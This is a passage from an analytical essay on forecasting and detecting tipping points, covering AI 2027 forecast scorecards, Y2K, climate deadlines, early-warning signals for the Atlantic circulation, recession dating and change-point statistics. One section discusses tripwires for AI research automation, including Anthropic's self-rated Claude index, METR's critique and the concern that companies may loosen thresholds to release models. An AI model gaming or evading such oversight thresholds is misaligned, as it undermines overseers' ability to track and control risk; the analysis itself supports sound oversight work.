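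Closing a hundredfold gap takes about seven doublings, or some 28 months at one doubling every four months, and Naam argues that real task lengths are growing more slowly than that. His data come from actual work, which is a great advantage over tests with tidy answers. But staff decide which tasks to give to AI, and if they hand over harder ones as the models improve, the success rate will understate the improvement. A company could also speed up its research a great deal with AI that reliably does only short tasks, if it does very many of them. Both verdicts on *AI 2027* could therefore be right by their own measures, and any single grade depends on which measure is used.

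### Too early and too late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on the regular panel it now runs was still substantially underestimating progress.

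On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the date for the first "weakly general" AI moved later between 2025 and mid-2026, while many researchers were shortening their timelines. By July 2026 the date was August 2028. The question's rules partly explain this. A single system must pass a conversational test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and explore every room of an old Atari game after limited practice. The conversational test refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that has not run since 2019. The question could stay open while an AI was transforming research, because nobody had put one system through all four tests.

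The Forum's executives expected new technology to spread sooner than it did, and the Olympiad forecast put a new ability later than it arrived. Forecasters surveyed about AI progress in 2025 made the opposite errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track a worldview like that of *AI 2027*. Respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88 per cent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81. They also expected AI companies to earn about half the revenue they did.

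Grades of longer-range forecasts are less informative before the forecast dates arrive. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later. But the "on track" grades are themselves forecasts, and all three of those predictions could turn out to be wrong next year.

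### Why dates recede

Forecasters who keep moving a date later are sometimes making excuses, but the date can also move when the original forecast is unchanged and time has simply passed without the event. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster considers an event equally likely in each year from 2026 to 2035. The median is the end of 2030. If nothing has happened by January 2030, six years of the range remain and the median becomes the end of 2032, two years later than before.

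In some forecasts, the predicted date stays the same distance away as time passes. If an event that has not yet happened has a 20 per cent chance of happening each year, the median date is always about three years away.

The time remaining is a better guide to whether a forecaster has changed their mind. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, roughly five years ahead. At the start of 2026 his median for the slightly easier automated coder was early 2032, about six years ahead. He had revised his forecast towards slower progress, which was the wrong direction if his November forecast is right.

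Wide ranges create a different problem because they are hard to test. Kokotajlo's 80 per cent range for expert-level AI, for example, spanned more than two decades. Such a range may well be honest, but almost no outcome could count against it. Checking whether a person's 80 per cent ranges contain the truth about 80 per cent of the time requires many such ranges, and the point at which AI research first sustains its own acceleration is a single event.

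### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some forecasts fail because people believe them and act to prevent what they predict. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and air traffic control could break down on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent an estimated 300 billion dollars or more on repairs, and very little went wrong on the day. Many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

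A simple example shows why the quiet night proved so little. Suppose the chance of serious failures is 80 per cent without repairs and 10 per cent with them. If a warning raises the chance of repairs from 10 to 90 per cent, the chance of serious failures falls from 73 to 17 per cent. A forecast of 73 per cent would have been correct without the warning, but would look badly wrong once the warning had led to repairs.

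The same reasoning can excuse any false alarm, so it needs independent evidence. For the year-2000 problem, that evidence is mixed. The economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that countries and organisations that had prepared little also had few failures, and argued that much of the spending was unnecessary. But suppliers often fixed software for all their customers at once, and some late starters relied less on old computers. The fault was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. The warning was probably right about the fault but too pessimistic about how far failures would spread.

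Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by stating what they assume about people's response. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given dates for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. But if companies agreed to the industry-wide pause that Lifland and his co-authors now urge, nobody could find out whether the 2027 forecast had been right.

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. A company that expects a rival to automate research next year has a reason to hurry to do the same, and investors who share the expectation have a reason to fund the effort. A correct date would then be weak evidence that the forecaster had understood the technology.

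### The case against deadlines

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, reported that in scenarios limiting warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030. Newspapers and campaigners presented this as a deadline of "12 years" to prevent catastrophe. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, argued that the IPCC should openly challenge that reading.

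They argue that 2030 was a point on a modelled path to a political target, and that the climate does not change abruptly when that date passes. Like the 1.5 °C limit, such a date can damage scientists' credibility if it passes without obvious change, and lead people to give up if they think the world has missed it. A countdown can also make drastic measures that people would reject in ordinary debate seem justified, and draw attention away from other goals that deserve consideration.

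The year-2000 problem is a good test of this view because its deadline worked. Everyone knew the exact date, since it came from the software rather than a model. The task was finite, and each organisation could check its own systems. Climate change has none of these features, because each tenth of a degree adds to the harm and no year separates success from failure.

AI is closer to the climate case. Its critical year comes from forecasts that shifted by years during 2026, and nobody can list the repairs that would make the date safe to pass. *AI 2027* drew a very large audience by putting a year in its title, but this also tied its authors' credibility to that year. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, many people will treat the whole warning as refuted, including the parts that did not depend on the year.

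Still, telling officials only that the danger is uncertain gives them an easy reason to wait, and a probability for each year is harder to campaign on than a countdown. Mowshowitz offers a compromise by judging a plan bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. A government could follow that advice by preparing emergency powers it can use next year and training evaluators whose skills will still matter in 2032.

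## Can a tipping point be seen coming?

Forecasts like *AI 2027* find a date by projecting a trend forward. Ecologists and climate scientists have also looked for signs in a system's own behaviour that a threshold is near. The best-known sign is critical slowing down, in which a system close to its threshold takes longer to recover from small disturbances. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) suggested that such signals might appear in systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate, but also called predicting a tipping point before a system reaches it "extremely difficult".

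### Why recovery slows

The recovery rate, α, measures how fast a disturbance fades. After one time step, a fraction ρ = e^(−α) of it remains. With a recovery rate of 1, a disturbance of 10 shrinks to 3.7 after one step and to 1.4 after two. With a rate of 0.1, it is still 9.0 after one step and 8.2 after two. If a random shock also hits the system at every step, then

x(t+1) = ρ × x(t) + shock

where x is the distance from the stable state. Someone who cannot observe the shocks can still measure two things in a record of x. The correlation between successive values equals ρ, and the variance equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − ρ².

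| Recovery rate | Correlation between successive values | Variance (shocks have variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 |

Successive values become more alike because most of each disturbance remains at the next step. The variance rises nearly fivefold because new shocks add to what remains of earlier ones. If the shocks arrive continuously instead of once per step, the variance is proportional to 1/α and rises tenfold.

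In the two-state equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, the recovery rate in the lower state is 3x² − 1, which falls to zero at the threshold. The next table assumes small, continuous shocks.

| r | Share of the way to the threshold | Recovery rate | Correlation, one time unit apart | Variance, compared with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 52% | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 78% | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
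| 0.38 | 99% | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

Most of the signal comes very late. When the system is more than three-quarters of the way to the threshold, its variance has only slightly more than doubled, which would be hard to notice in a short record. By r = 0.38 the signal is strong, but by then a small push is enough to tip the system.

### Testing the signals

The most convincing tests of early warning signals are experiments. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes one in which ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. But the food web was already reorganising by then, so a manager would have had less time to prevent the change than that year suggests.

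Nobody can repeat the climate's history, so climate scientists test the signals on past events. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues found slowing down before abrupt shifts in the distant past (*Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, 2008). Boettiger and Hastings object to tests of this kind because researchers choose the cases knowing that an abrupt change followed (*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, 2012). They compare the error to a Californian trial in the 1960s, in which an expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the victim's description at less than 1 in 12 million, although several innocent people in a city of millions might match it.

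Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. Conditions never changed, so there was no approaching tipping point to warn of. Even so, 266 of 1,000 populations collapsed by chance, and many of those showed the warning signals of rising variance and correlation beforehand. A chance collapse happens through a quick run of bad years. Those years lie far from the average, which raises variance, and resemble one another, which raises correlation.

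Boettiger and Hastings count these warnings as false alarms even though the populations did collapse, because at the time of each warning the population still tended strongly to return to its normal size and was unlikely to die out. A model-based method, which looks for the specific pattern of an approaching threshold, gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, though they do not claim that it never would.

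Studying only collapsed systems also doesn't show a manager how likely a system with a warning signal is to collapse. For example, if a signal appears in 80 per cent of lakes that are heading for collapse and in 10 per cent of healthy ones, and one lake in fifty is heading for collapse, then only about one in seven lakes with the signal is in danger.

Scheffer and colleagues, quoted in Kloor's *Just Before Collapse* (2009), say that people may learn where thresholds lie in systems that tip repeatedly, such as lakes and fields. But *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a review, notes that most studies rely on models, partly because long and accurate records are rare, and cites a large analysis of field data in which threshold responses were rarely detectable. Machine learning can find tipping points in artificial data, but according to *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025)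 researchers have scarcely tried it on real data.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The boldest use of the signals is a forecast for the Atlantic overturning circulation, whose uncertain threshold was Kopp and colleagues' main example. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated that the circulation would collapse around 2065, with a 95 per cent range of 2037 to 2109.

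Continuous direct measurements of the current began only in 2004, so the Ditlevsens used a substitute, the sea surface temperature in part of the North Atlantic since 1870. They subtracted twice the change in the global average to remove the effect of global warming. Variance and correlation, calculated over 50-year windows, rose above their normal range around 1970. The Ditlevsens then fitted an equation with a threshold, assumed that conditions had been moving towards that threshold at a constant speed since 1924, and calculated when conditions would reach it.

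The Ditlevsens' own analysis shows how short the useful period for a warning can be. In one simulation, conditions take 140 years to reach the threshold. With 50 years of data in each window, the rise in variance becomes reliably detectable about 60 years before the threshold. In the last 20 years or so, random shocks are likely to tip the system early. The estimated date depends heavily on the substitute. When they subtracted the global average only once, the estimate moved from 2065 to 2123, with a range from 2075 to 2288.

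Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tried the method on 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip. It always produced a date for the collapse, because it assumes that there is one. They also found problems with the temperature record. Measurements were sparse until the mid-twentieth century, and the procedure that filled the gaps in the Ditlevsens' data pulled missing values towards the average. This makes the early ocean look calmer than it was, so part of the later rise in variance is artificial. Using a different temperature dataset moved the estimated date into the 3000s, and using a different indirect measure of the current moved it past the year 4700. After allowing for uncertainty in the data, they got a range from 2050 to infinity.

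This is a decisive objection to the date, because the Ditlevsens had said their range held only if their model was approximately right, and Ben-Yami and colleagues showed that the method cannot detect when the model is wrong. The objection does not refute the warning itself. Ben-Yami and colleagues still think the circulation has become less stable, because its recovery rate has fallen significantly even after they allow for the uncertain data. They consider this a much safer claim than a date, since it describes the past and assumes nothing about future emissions.

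Johannes Lohmann, a physicist at the University of Copenhagen, doubts even the safer claim. In *Predicting tipping points* (2026), he points out that the theory assumes conditions change slowly enough for the system to keep up, whereas greenhouse gases are rising fast compared with the deep ocean's response. He simulated a simple system 10,000 times, moving conditions quickly past its threshold each time. A clear warning came long after conditions had crossed the threshold, just before the system tipped.

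Lohmann also describes a "catch-22". The signals are attractive because they need no detailed model of the system, but without one, researchers cannot tell whether a major collapse or a small reorganisation will follow, even if they confirm that a signal is critical slowing down. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, have several stable states, in some of which only the north or the south has melted.

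Some oceanographers have accepted this and look for signs specific to the Atlantic. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse in a full climate model and found that the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary reaches a minimum before the collapse. Estimates based on observations suggested that the real current was on its way to tipping. In a later ocean simulation, described in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) found that the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Such signs are easier to interpret than a rise in variance, but their reliability depends on the simulations. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*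 notes that recent work has found new mechanisms that should stabilise the current.

More direct data would help, but only slowly. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*, a review, cites an estimate that it takes 29 to 67 years of direct measurements to detect even a decline in the current with 90 per cent confidence. Counting from 2004, that means between 2033 and 2071. Statistical warning signals may take much longer to detect. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports that in one climate model the signals gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

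### Used electric cars in Britain

Two of the researchers on that study later looked for the same signals in a market. In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) used daily data from Auto Trader, Britain's largest car-selling website, from 2018 to July 2023. They measured the share of advert views that went to electric cars, mostly second-hand ones. They treated the dominance of petrol and diesel cars as the stable state and sudden bursts of interest in electric cars as disturbances.

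Of the five such bursts, two followed government announcements of a ban on new petrol cars, one followed a fuel shortage and two followed jumps in fuel prices. Interest fell back soon after the November 2020 announcement, but took more than six times as long to do so after the June 2022 price jump. Correlation and variance also rose significantly over the whole period. In some of the cheaper price bands, interest seemed to tip in December 2022.

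Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that the bursts push up correlation and variance directly, and that within separate price bands the rises were mostly not statistically significant. Interest may also have faded more slowly because the disturbances lasted longer, since an announcement happens on one day but fuel can stay expensive for weeks. Boulton and colleagues argue that their measure allows for differences between events because it uses only the change relative to each peak, but this corrects for the size of a burst, not for how long its cause lasted. The share of views also started very low, and as a small share grows, its fluctuations usually grow too, with or without a threshold.

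Because the signals can rise for other reasons, Boulton and colleagues rely on Norway, with its large tax exemptions, for independent evidence that car markets can tip. Sales have not settled the question either, because fast growth alone does not show that there is a threshold. *Second-Hand, In Demand?*, by the charging company char.gy, gives industry figures in which battery cars rose from 1.7 per cent of British used-car sales in 2023 to 2.5 per cent in 2024.

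### Why AI progress is a poor fit

AI capability has no stable level to which it returns after a disturbance, since it keeps rising. One could treat the pace of progress as the state instead. Suppose that a company's staff and chips triple every year, that λ and β in Chan and colleagues' equation both equal 1, and that a 1 per cent improvement in software raises research effort by p per cent. The growth rate of software, g, then follows

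dg/dt = g × [n − (1 − p) × g]

where n is the growth rate of staff and chips, about 1.1 a year. The pace settles at n/(1 − p), and acceleration becomes self-sustaining at p = 1. If something knocks the pace off course, it recovers at the rate n, whatever the value of p.

| p | Improvement in software each year | Time for half of a disturbance to fade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 0.5 | 9-fold | 7.6 months |
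| 0.75 | 81-fold | 7.6 months |

In this model, the company's pace rises ever more steeply as p approaches 1, with none of the slowing down that usually signals a tipping point. Real research is more complicated, but there is no reason to expect that signal here.

Even if the signal existed, there would be too little data to find it. The Ditlevsens had about 1,800 monthly temperatures. Any one company releases a leading AI model every few months at most, so five years might provide twenty values. With so few, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.37 could easily fall anywhere between 0 and 0.8.

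The tests also change. Developers retire a test when models approach full marks, and METR introduced a new version of its task-length measure in early 2026. Ben-Yami and colleagues describe how joining the records of several satellites can create a rise in correlation that is not caused by any change in the forest or ocean being observed. Joining scores from successive AI tests carries the same risk.

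### Tripwires

AI companies and governments can instead set tripwires, which means choosing a level of some measured indicator in advance and promising a response if it is reached. They do not need to know where the tipping point is, but they must set the tripwire low enough to leave time to respond. Tripwires therefore work best on leading indicators, which move before the outcome people are worried about. For instance, the share of research that AI does should rise before the pace of progress does.

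Anthropic's best-known threshold for AI research is the point at which AI speeds up research enough for two years of progress to happen in one. This threshold measures the outcome that matters, but it is a milestone, not a tipping point, and observers can confirm it only after the faster progress has happened. Going by METR's November finding, Anthropic may have crossed it well before outsiders could tell.

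In September 2026 Anthropic published a leading indicator, an index of the share of its AI research that its Claude models "lead", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The index rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which allows far more work to be rated than people could manage, but any error in how the models judge their own contribution would also be in the index. The index also measures how much work Claude leads, not how much that work matters. If Claude led mostly routine tasks, 26 per cent would overstate its effect on the pace of research.

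In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic had relied on weaker evidence, a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR replied that the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

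METR's more important criticism was that the argument missed that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Acceleration may become self-sustaining while people still do much of the work, so a company that set its tripwire at full automation could pass the tipping point before reaching the tripwire.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Such evidence can reassure people about a model already in use, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release it. METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

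### How late is the measurement, and where should the wire go?

Every indicator takes time to show a clear change, and news of that change takes more time to reach the people who must act. Suppose that AI normally gains 15 points a year on some index, and that one model's score can easily lie 3 points off the trend. If the pace doubles, new models pull away from the old trend by 1.25 points a month, so the gap takes nearly five months to reach 6 points, twice the usual scatter. In that time, AI makes as much progress as it would have made in almost ten months at the old pace.

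Publication adds to the delay. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but "now seems like quite a while".

Anthropic's index shows how much these delays affect where the tripwire should be. Suppose that the danger begins when Claude leads half of the research, a figure invented for this example, and that measuring, publishing and responding take four months in all. The index was 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, but two readings cannot show whether it is rising in a straight line or along an S-curve. The tripwire must be at 33 per cent if the rise is a straight line, and at 9 per cent, a level the index passed before August, if it is an S-curve.

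A low tripwire is safer if the danger is real, but it will sometimes raise false alarms, and people may stop taking it seriously. Using several indicators reduces this problem only if they broadly agree. Mowshowitz points out that two indicators disagreed about an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. On a general capability index, it was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. On a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 54.8 per cent on that test, so a tripwire at 52 per cent would have gone off for Mythos Preview, reset for Mythos 5, and gone off again for Model 2.

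A company that sets its own risk threshold can also change it. The August report defined Anthropic's thresholds in more detail. Mowshowitz considers the new definition for AI research harder to understand but acceptable. However, he expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model that has not technically crossed a threshold. He would let them loosen a rule on good evidence, but would require much stronger evidence when a model is about to cross the threshold, because a company in a hurry to release a model will easily find reasons to exempt it. The independent evaluators to whom Amodei has promised the same access as employees could check the measurements and report whether the definition had changed since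 the previous measurement.

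## How is a tipping point identified afterwards?

An evaluator can confirm that a measurement has jumped without knowing whether the jump will last. In *On the Concept of Turning Point*, the sociologist Andrew Abbott (1997) argues that turning points can, by definition, be identified only afterwards. A turning point separates two stretches of history that run in different directions, so nobody can tell it from a temporary fluctuation until enough of the second stretch has happened. A blog post, Understanding Society's *Turning points* (2008), gives an example of people declaring a turning point too soon. When Nguyen Van Thieu took office in South Vietnam in 1967, observers announced a new era, but the old policies continued and the country kept sliding towards defeat.

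### A year to date a recession

Even routine turning points take a long time to date. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides in which months the economy peaked and hit bottom. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) listed the start of the recovery in November 2001 as the latest turning point. Eleven months later, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) reported the committee's decision that a recession had begun in December 2007, a few weeks before the January list came out.

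| Turning point | Month | Announcement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months |
| Bottom | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 months |
| Peak | December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months |
| Bottom | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 months |
| Peak | February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months |
| Bottom | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 months |

The committee announced the start of the 2001 recession in the month it ended, and the start of the 2020 recession after it had ended.

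Some of the delay is unavoidable, because the committee defines a recession as a decline that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and nobody can check how long a decline will last in its first month. The rest comes from the data, which government agencies later revise, as the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) explains. Different measures also turn at different times. Employment peaked in November 2007 in the household survey and in December in the survey of employers. Industrial production peaked in January 2008, and sales by manufacturers and traders peaked in June. One of the two main estimates of national output was higher in the second quarter of 2008 than at any time in 2007. The committee gave most weight to the employers' survey, which had fallen every month since December.

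People could act before the recession was officially dated. The Federal Reserve had been cutting interest rates since September 2007, and *Do you see what they see?* (2008), a post on the Atlanta Fed's Macroblog, said the committee had "confirmed" the recession more than declared it.

### Estimating when a trend broke

The committee relies on judgement, but statisticians have a standard method for estimating a change point, the date when the trend of a series shifted. Suppose an index gains 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5 points in eight successive quarters. The average gain is the slope of the index's trend, because an index that gained the same amount every quarter would follow a straight line.

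The first step is to fit a single trend to the eight quarterly gains. Their average is 4, and their squared differences from it add up to 12. The second step is to fit two trends, with a break at some date. With a break after the second quarter, the averages are 2.5 and 4.5, and the squared differences from them add up to 6. The third step is to repeat this for every date that leaves at least two quarters on each side, and the last is to pick the date with the smallest total. The right-hand column of the table repeats these steps after a ninth quarter in which the index gains 8 points.

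| Break after quarter | Total squared error, 8 quarters | Total squared error, 9 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 12.0 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 16.8 |
| 4 | **4.0** | 11.2 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | **10.2** |
| 7 | – | 15.4 |

With eight quarters of data, the best estimate is that the average gain rose from 3 to 5 points after the fourth quarter. Adding a ninth quarter changes the estimate to a rise from 3.5 to 6.3 points after the sixth. The new value moves the estimated break by half a year, although the first eight values are unchanged. If the ninth value had been 7, the estimated break would have stayed after the fourth quarter.

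### Why the best date flatters the evidence

Two trends always fit at least as well as one, so a smaller error does not establish a break. The usual check compares the improvement with the scatter that remains:

F = (12 − 4) / (4/6) = 12

In 4/6, the 4 is the remaining error and the 6 is the eight values minus the two averages. If someone had named the fourth quarter in advance, and the gains follow a bell curve around their average, chance alone would produce an F of 12 or more about 1.3 per cent of the time. But the analyst tried five dates and kept the best, so the probability that at least one would reach 12 by chance can be as high as 6.7 per cent.

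The problem grows with the number of dates tested. In a long series, an analyst who names one date in advance can treat an F above about 3.8 as significant at the 5 per cent level. An analyst who uses the same threshold after searching the middle 70 per cent of the dates will find a "significant" break about four times in ten when there is none. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how large the largest F tends to be when the trend never changed. The correct threshold for that search is about 8.7. Card and colleagues guarded against this problem in their estimates of neighbourhood tipping by locating the break in two-thirds of the data and measuring it in the rest.

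Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to series with several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the set of dates with the smallest total error. It adds another break only if the error falls by more than a search through unbroken data would typically achieve. They also showed how to calculate a range for each date, whose width depends mainly on how large the shift is compared with the scatter. Many more years of data make it clearer that a break occurred but hardly narrow the range for its date.

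### A break is not yet a tipping point

A trend can pass these tests without any sudden change. Suppose the quarterly gains had been 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so that the pace rose by the same amount every quarter. The best break would still fall after the fourth quarter, with an F of 19.2, much higher than in the first example. The F is high only because two flat averages fit a rising line better than one does.

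A real break in the data can also come from outside the system. When the Census Bureau widened its question about firms' use of AI in late 2025, the recorded share jumped, and a change-point test would very probably have detected the jump. Doubling a company's research budget might also produce a break. Neither break would have the self-reinforcing feedback or the persistence that a tipping point requires.

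Identifying a tipping point in a historical case therefore takes more evidence than a date. In April 2014, an unelected emergency manager switched Flint, Michigan, to water from the Flint River without proper treatment, and lead poisoned many residents. People in the city and the media often called the resulting water crisis a tipping point. Researchers suspected that it had tipped Flint's food system into a fairer and more secure state. They tested this on records from 2010 to 2020, using the four conditions that Milkoreit and colleagues had drawn from the literature.

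| Condition | Evidence needed | What they found in Flint |
|---|---|---|
| More than one stable state | The system's structure and functions differ before and after | Charities that had competed began to cooperate, but food security did not change significantly |
| Abruptness | Change much faster than the system's usual rate | Food bank deliveries jumped by 326 per cent, mostly bottled water, then returned to their earlier level in 2019 |
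| Feedback | A closed loop in which the change causes more change | Only chains of events, none of which closed into a loop |
| Limited reversibility | Going back takes more than removing the cause | Not tested, because the earlier conditions had failed |

The researchers concluded that the food system had not tipped. Feedback was the hardest condition to assess, since they could not tell whether there was no feedback loop or they had missed it. This makes the method better at ruling cases out than at confirming them. A researcher who finds a lasting change but no loop has to leave the question open. The method is also stricter about abruptness than the later definition by Abrams and colleagues.

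### Was another path open?

Political scientists have a related idea, the critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than before or afterwards. A historian who claims to have found one must show which options were available at the time, who could have chosen them and how the later course would have differed.

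An institution that nearly changed and then settled back still went through a critical juncture, provided that change had been a real possibility. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that historians who start from changes and trace them backwards never see these near misses. Boettiger and Hastings criticized studying early warning signals only in systems that collapsed for the same reason. Capoccia's research on European democracies between the world wars therefore compares countries where democracy broke down with countries where it survived a similar crisis. Anyone who calls a period a critical juncture must also specify what it was critical for, because a year that transformed a country's party system may have left its courts untouched.

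Arthur describes an island on which drivers drift by chance towards one side of the road. Capoccia and Kelemen reject this as a model for politics. In continental Europe, governments largely decided which side people drove on. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. In their account, the decisive moment came when a few powerful people had unusual freedom to choose.

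They also state that "a tipping point is not a critical juncture", because a slowly accumulating cause makes the outcome steadily more likely, with no short period in which decisions matter unusually. The distinction is useful but too sharp, since a slow cause can also create a short period in which a single decision settles the outcome. In the two-state equation, a slow rise in r shrinks the push needed to tip the system until a small one is enough. Identifying a tipping point requires evidence of a feedback and a persistent new state, while identifying a critical juncture requires evidence of an alternative that someone could have taken.

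### When did modern growth begin?

The start of modern economic growth is hard to date, even in retrospect. The traditional date is the Industrial Revolution, around 1800, but *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) puts the start of productivity growth in England at about 1600.

Wages alone could not reveal it, because plagues moved them so much. When workers became scarce after the Black Death of 1348, those who survived earned more without producing any better. Bouscasse and his co-authors therefore start from a simple relation between wages, workers and productivity:

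log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log number of workers

The Black Death provides an estimate of α, which measures how strongly wages respond to population. Dividing the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s by the change in population gives 0.70. If the population halves and productivity stays the same, wages should therefore rise by about 62 per cent. Any further rise counts as productivity growth. By the 1630s, England's population and wages were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. After that, population and wages began to rise together.

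The date of the break is less certain than the headline suggests. Bouscasse and colleagues allowed one break between 1550 and 1800 and calculated its probability for each decade. The probability is highest for the first decade of the 1600s and stays high for the next two. The probability that the break came before 1640 is 60 per cent, and that it came before 1680 is 73 per cent. They chose 1600 "for expositional simplicity", although it is also the most likely date in their fuller models.

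They set the second break at 1810 because of the Industrial Revolution, rather than searching for its date, and its size depends on the model. In the simple version, productivity growth jumps from 4 to 19 per cent a decade. When they let land become less important to production as coal replaced animals and firewood, growth rises only from about 2 to 5 per cent a decade.

The estimates also differ between drafts. The abstract of the 2021 draft, reproduced in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, puts growth at 4 per cent a decade until 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues' 2023 draft puts it at 3 per cent until 1760 and 6 per cent from 1770. The version published in 2025 lowers the early rate again, to 2 per cent. All of them give 1600 as the first break, which gives some support to that date, though the drafts share most of their data and method.

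Other researchers' dates differ by centuries, partly because they measure different things. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues found slow growth in British output per person from 1270 onwards. Gregory Clark, who calculated productivity from wages, rents and other prices, found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. They acknowledge that their method assumes employers paid workers in proportion to what they produced. If employers' power over workers gradually weakened, the calculation would count the resulting rise in wages as higher productivity.

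The date helps rule out some causes. Many economists trace English growth to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and, they argue, made property more secure. If growth began in 1600, the Revolution cannot have started it. The estimated chance of a break before 1680 is 73 per cent, so the date is good evidence against this theory but does not refute it. The estimates also show no marked speed-up just after 1688. Earlier candidates include the Reformation, printing and overseas trade, and the date alone is not enough to choose between them.

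Dating the change in growth to 1600 does not make it a tipping point. At 2 per cent a decade, productivity takes about 350 years to double, and nobody in 1650 could have noticed the change. The calculation does not test whether early growth caused later growth. It was also unclear for a long time whether the growth would last. In the model, population responds so slowly that a few centuries of modest progress could raise wages well above their usual level before they sank back, and historians know of several such golden ages that faded. England's growth after 1600 looks different because of what followed, especially the use of coal. Capoccia and Kelemen's test also requires a decision around 1600 that could have gone another way and left England without growth, and a change point does not help to find one.

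### Why it looks obvious later

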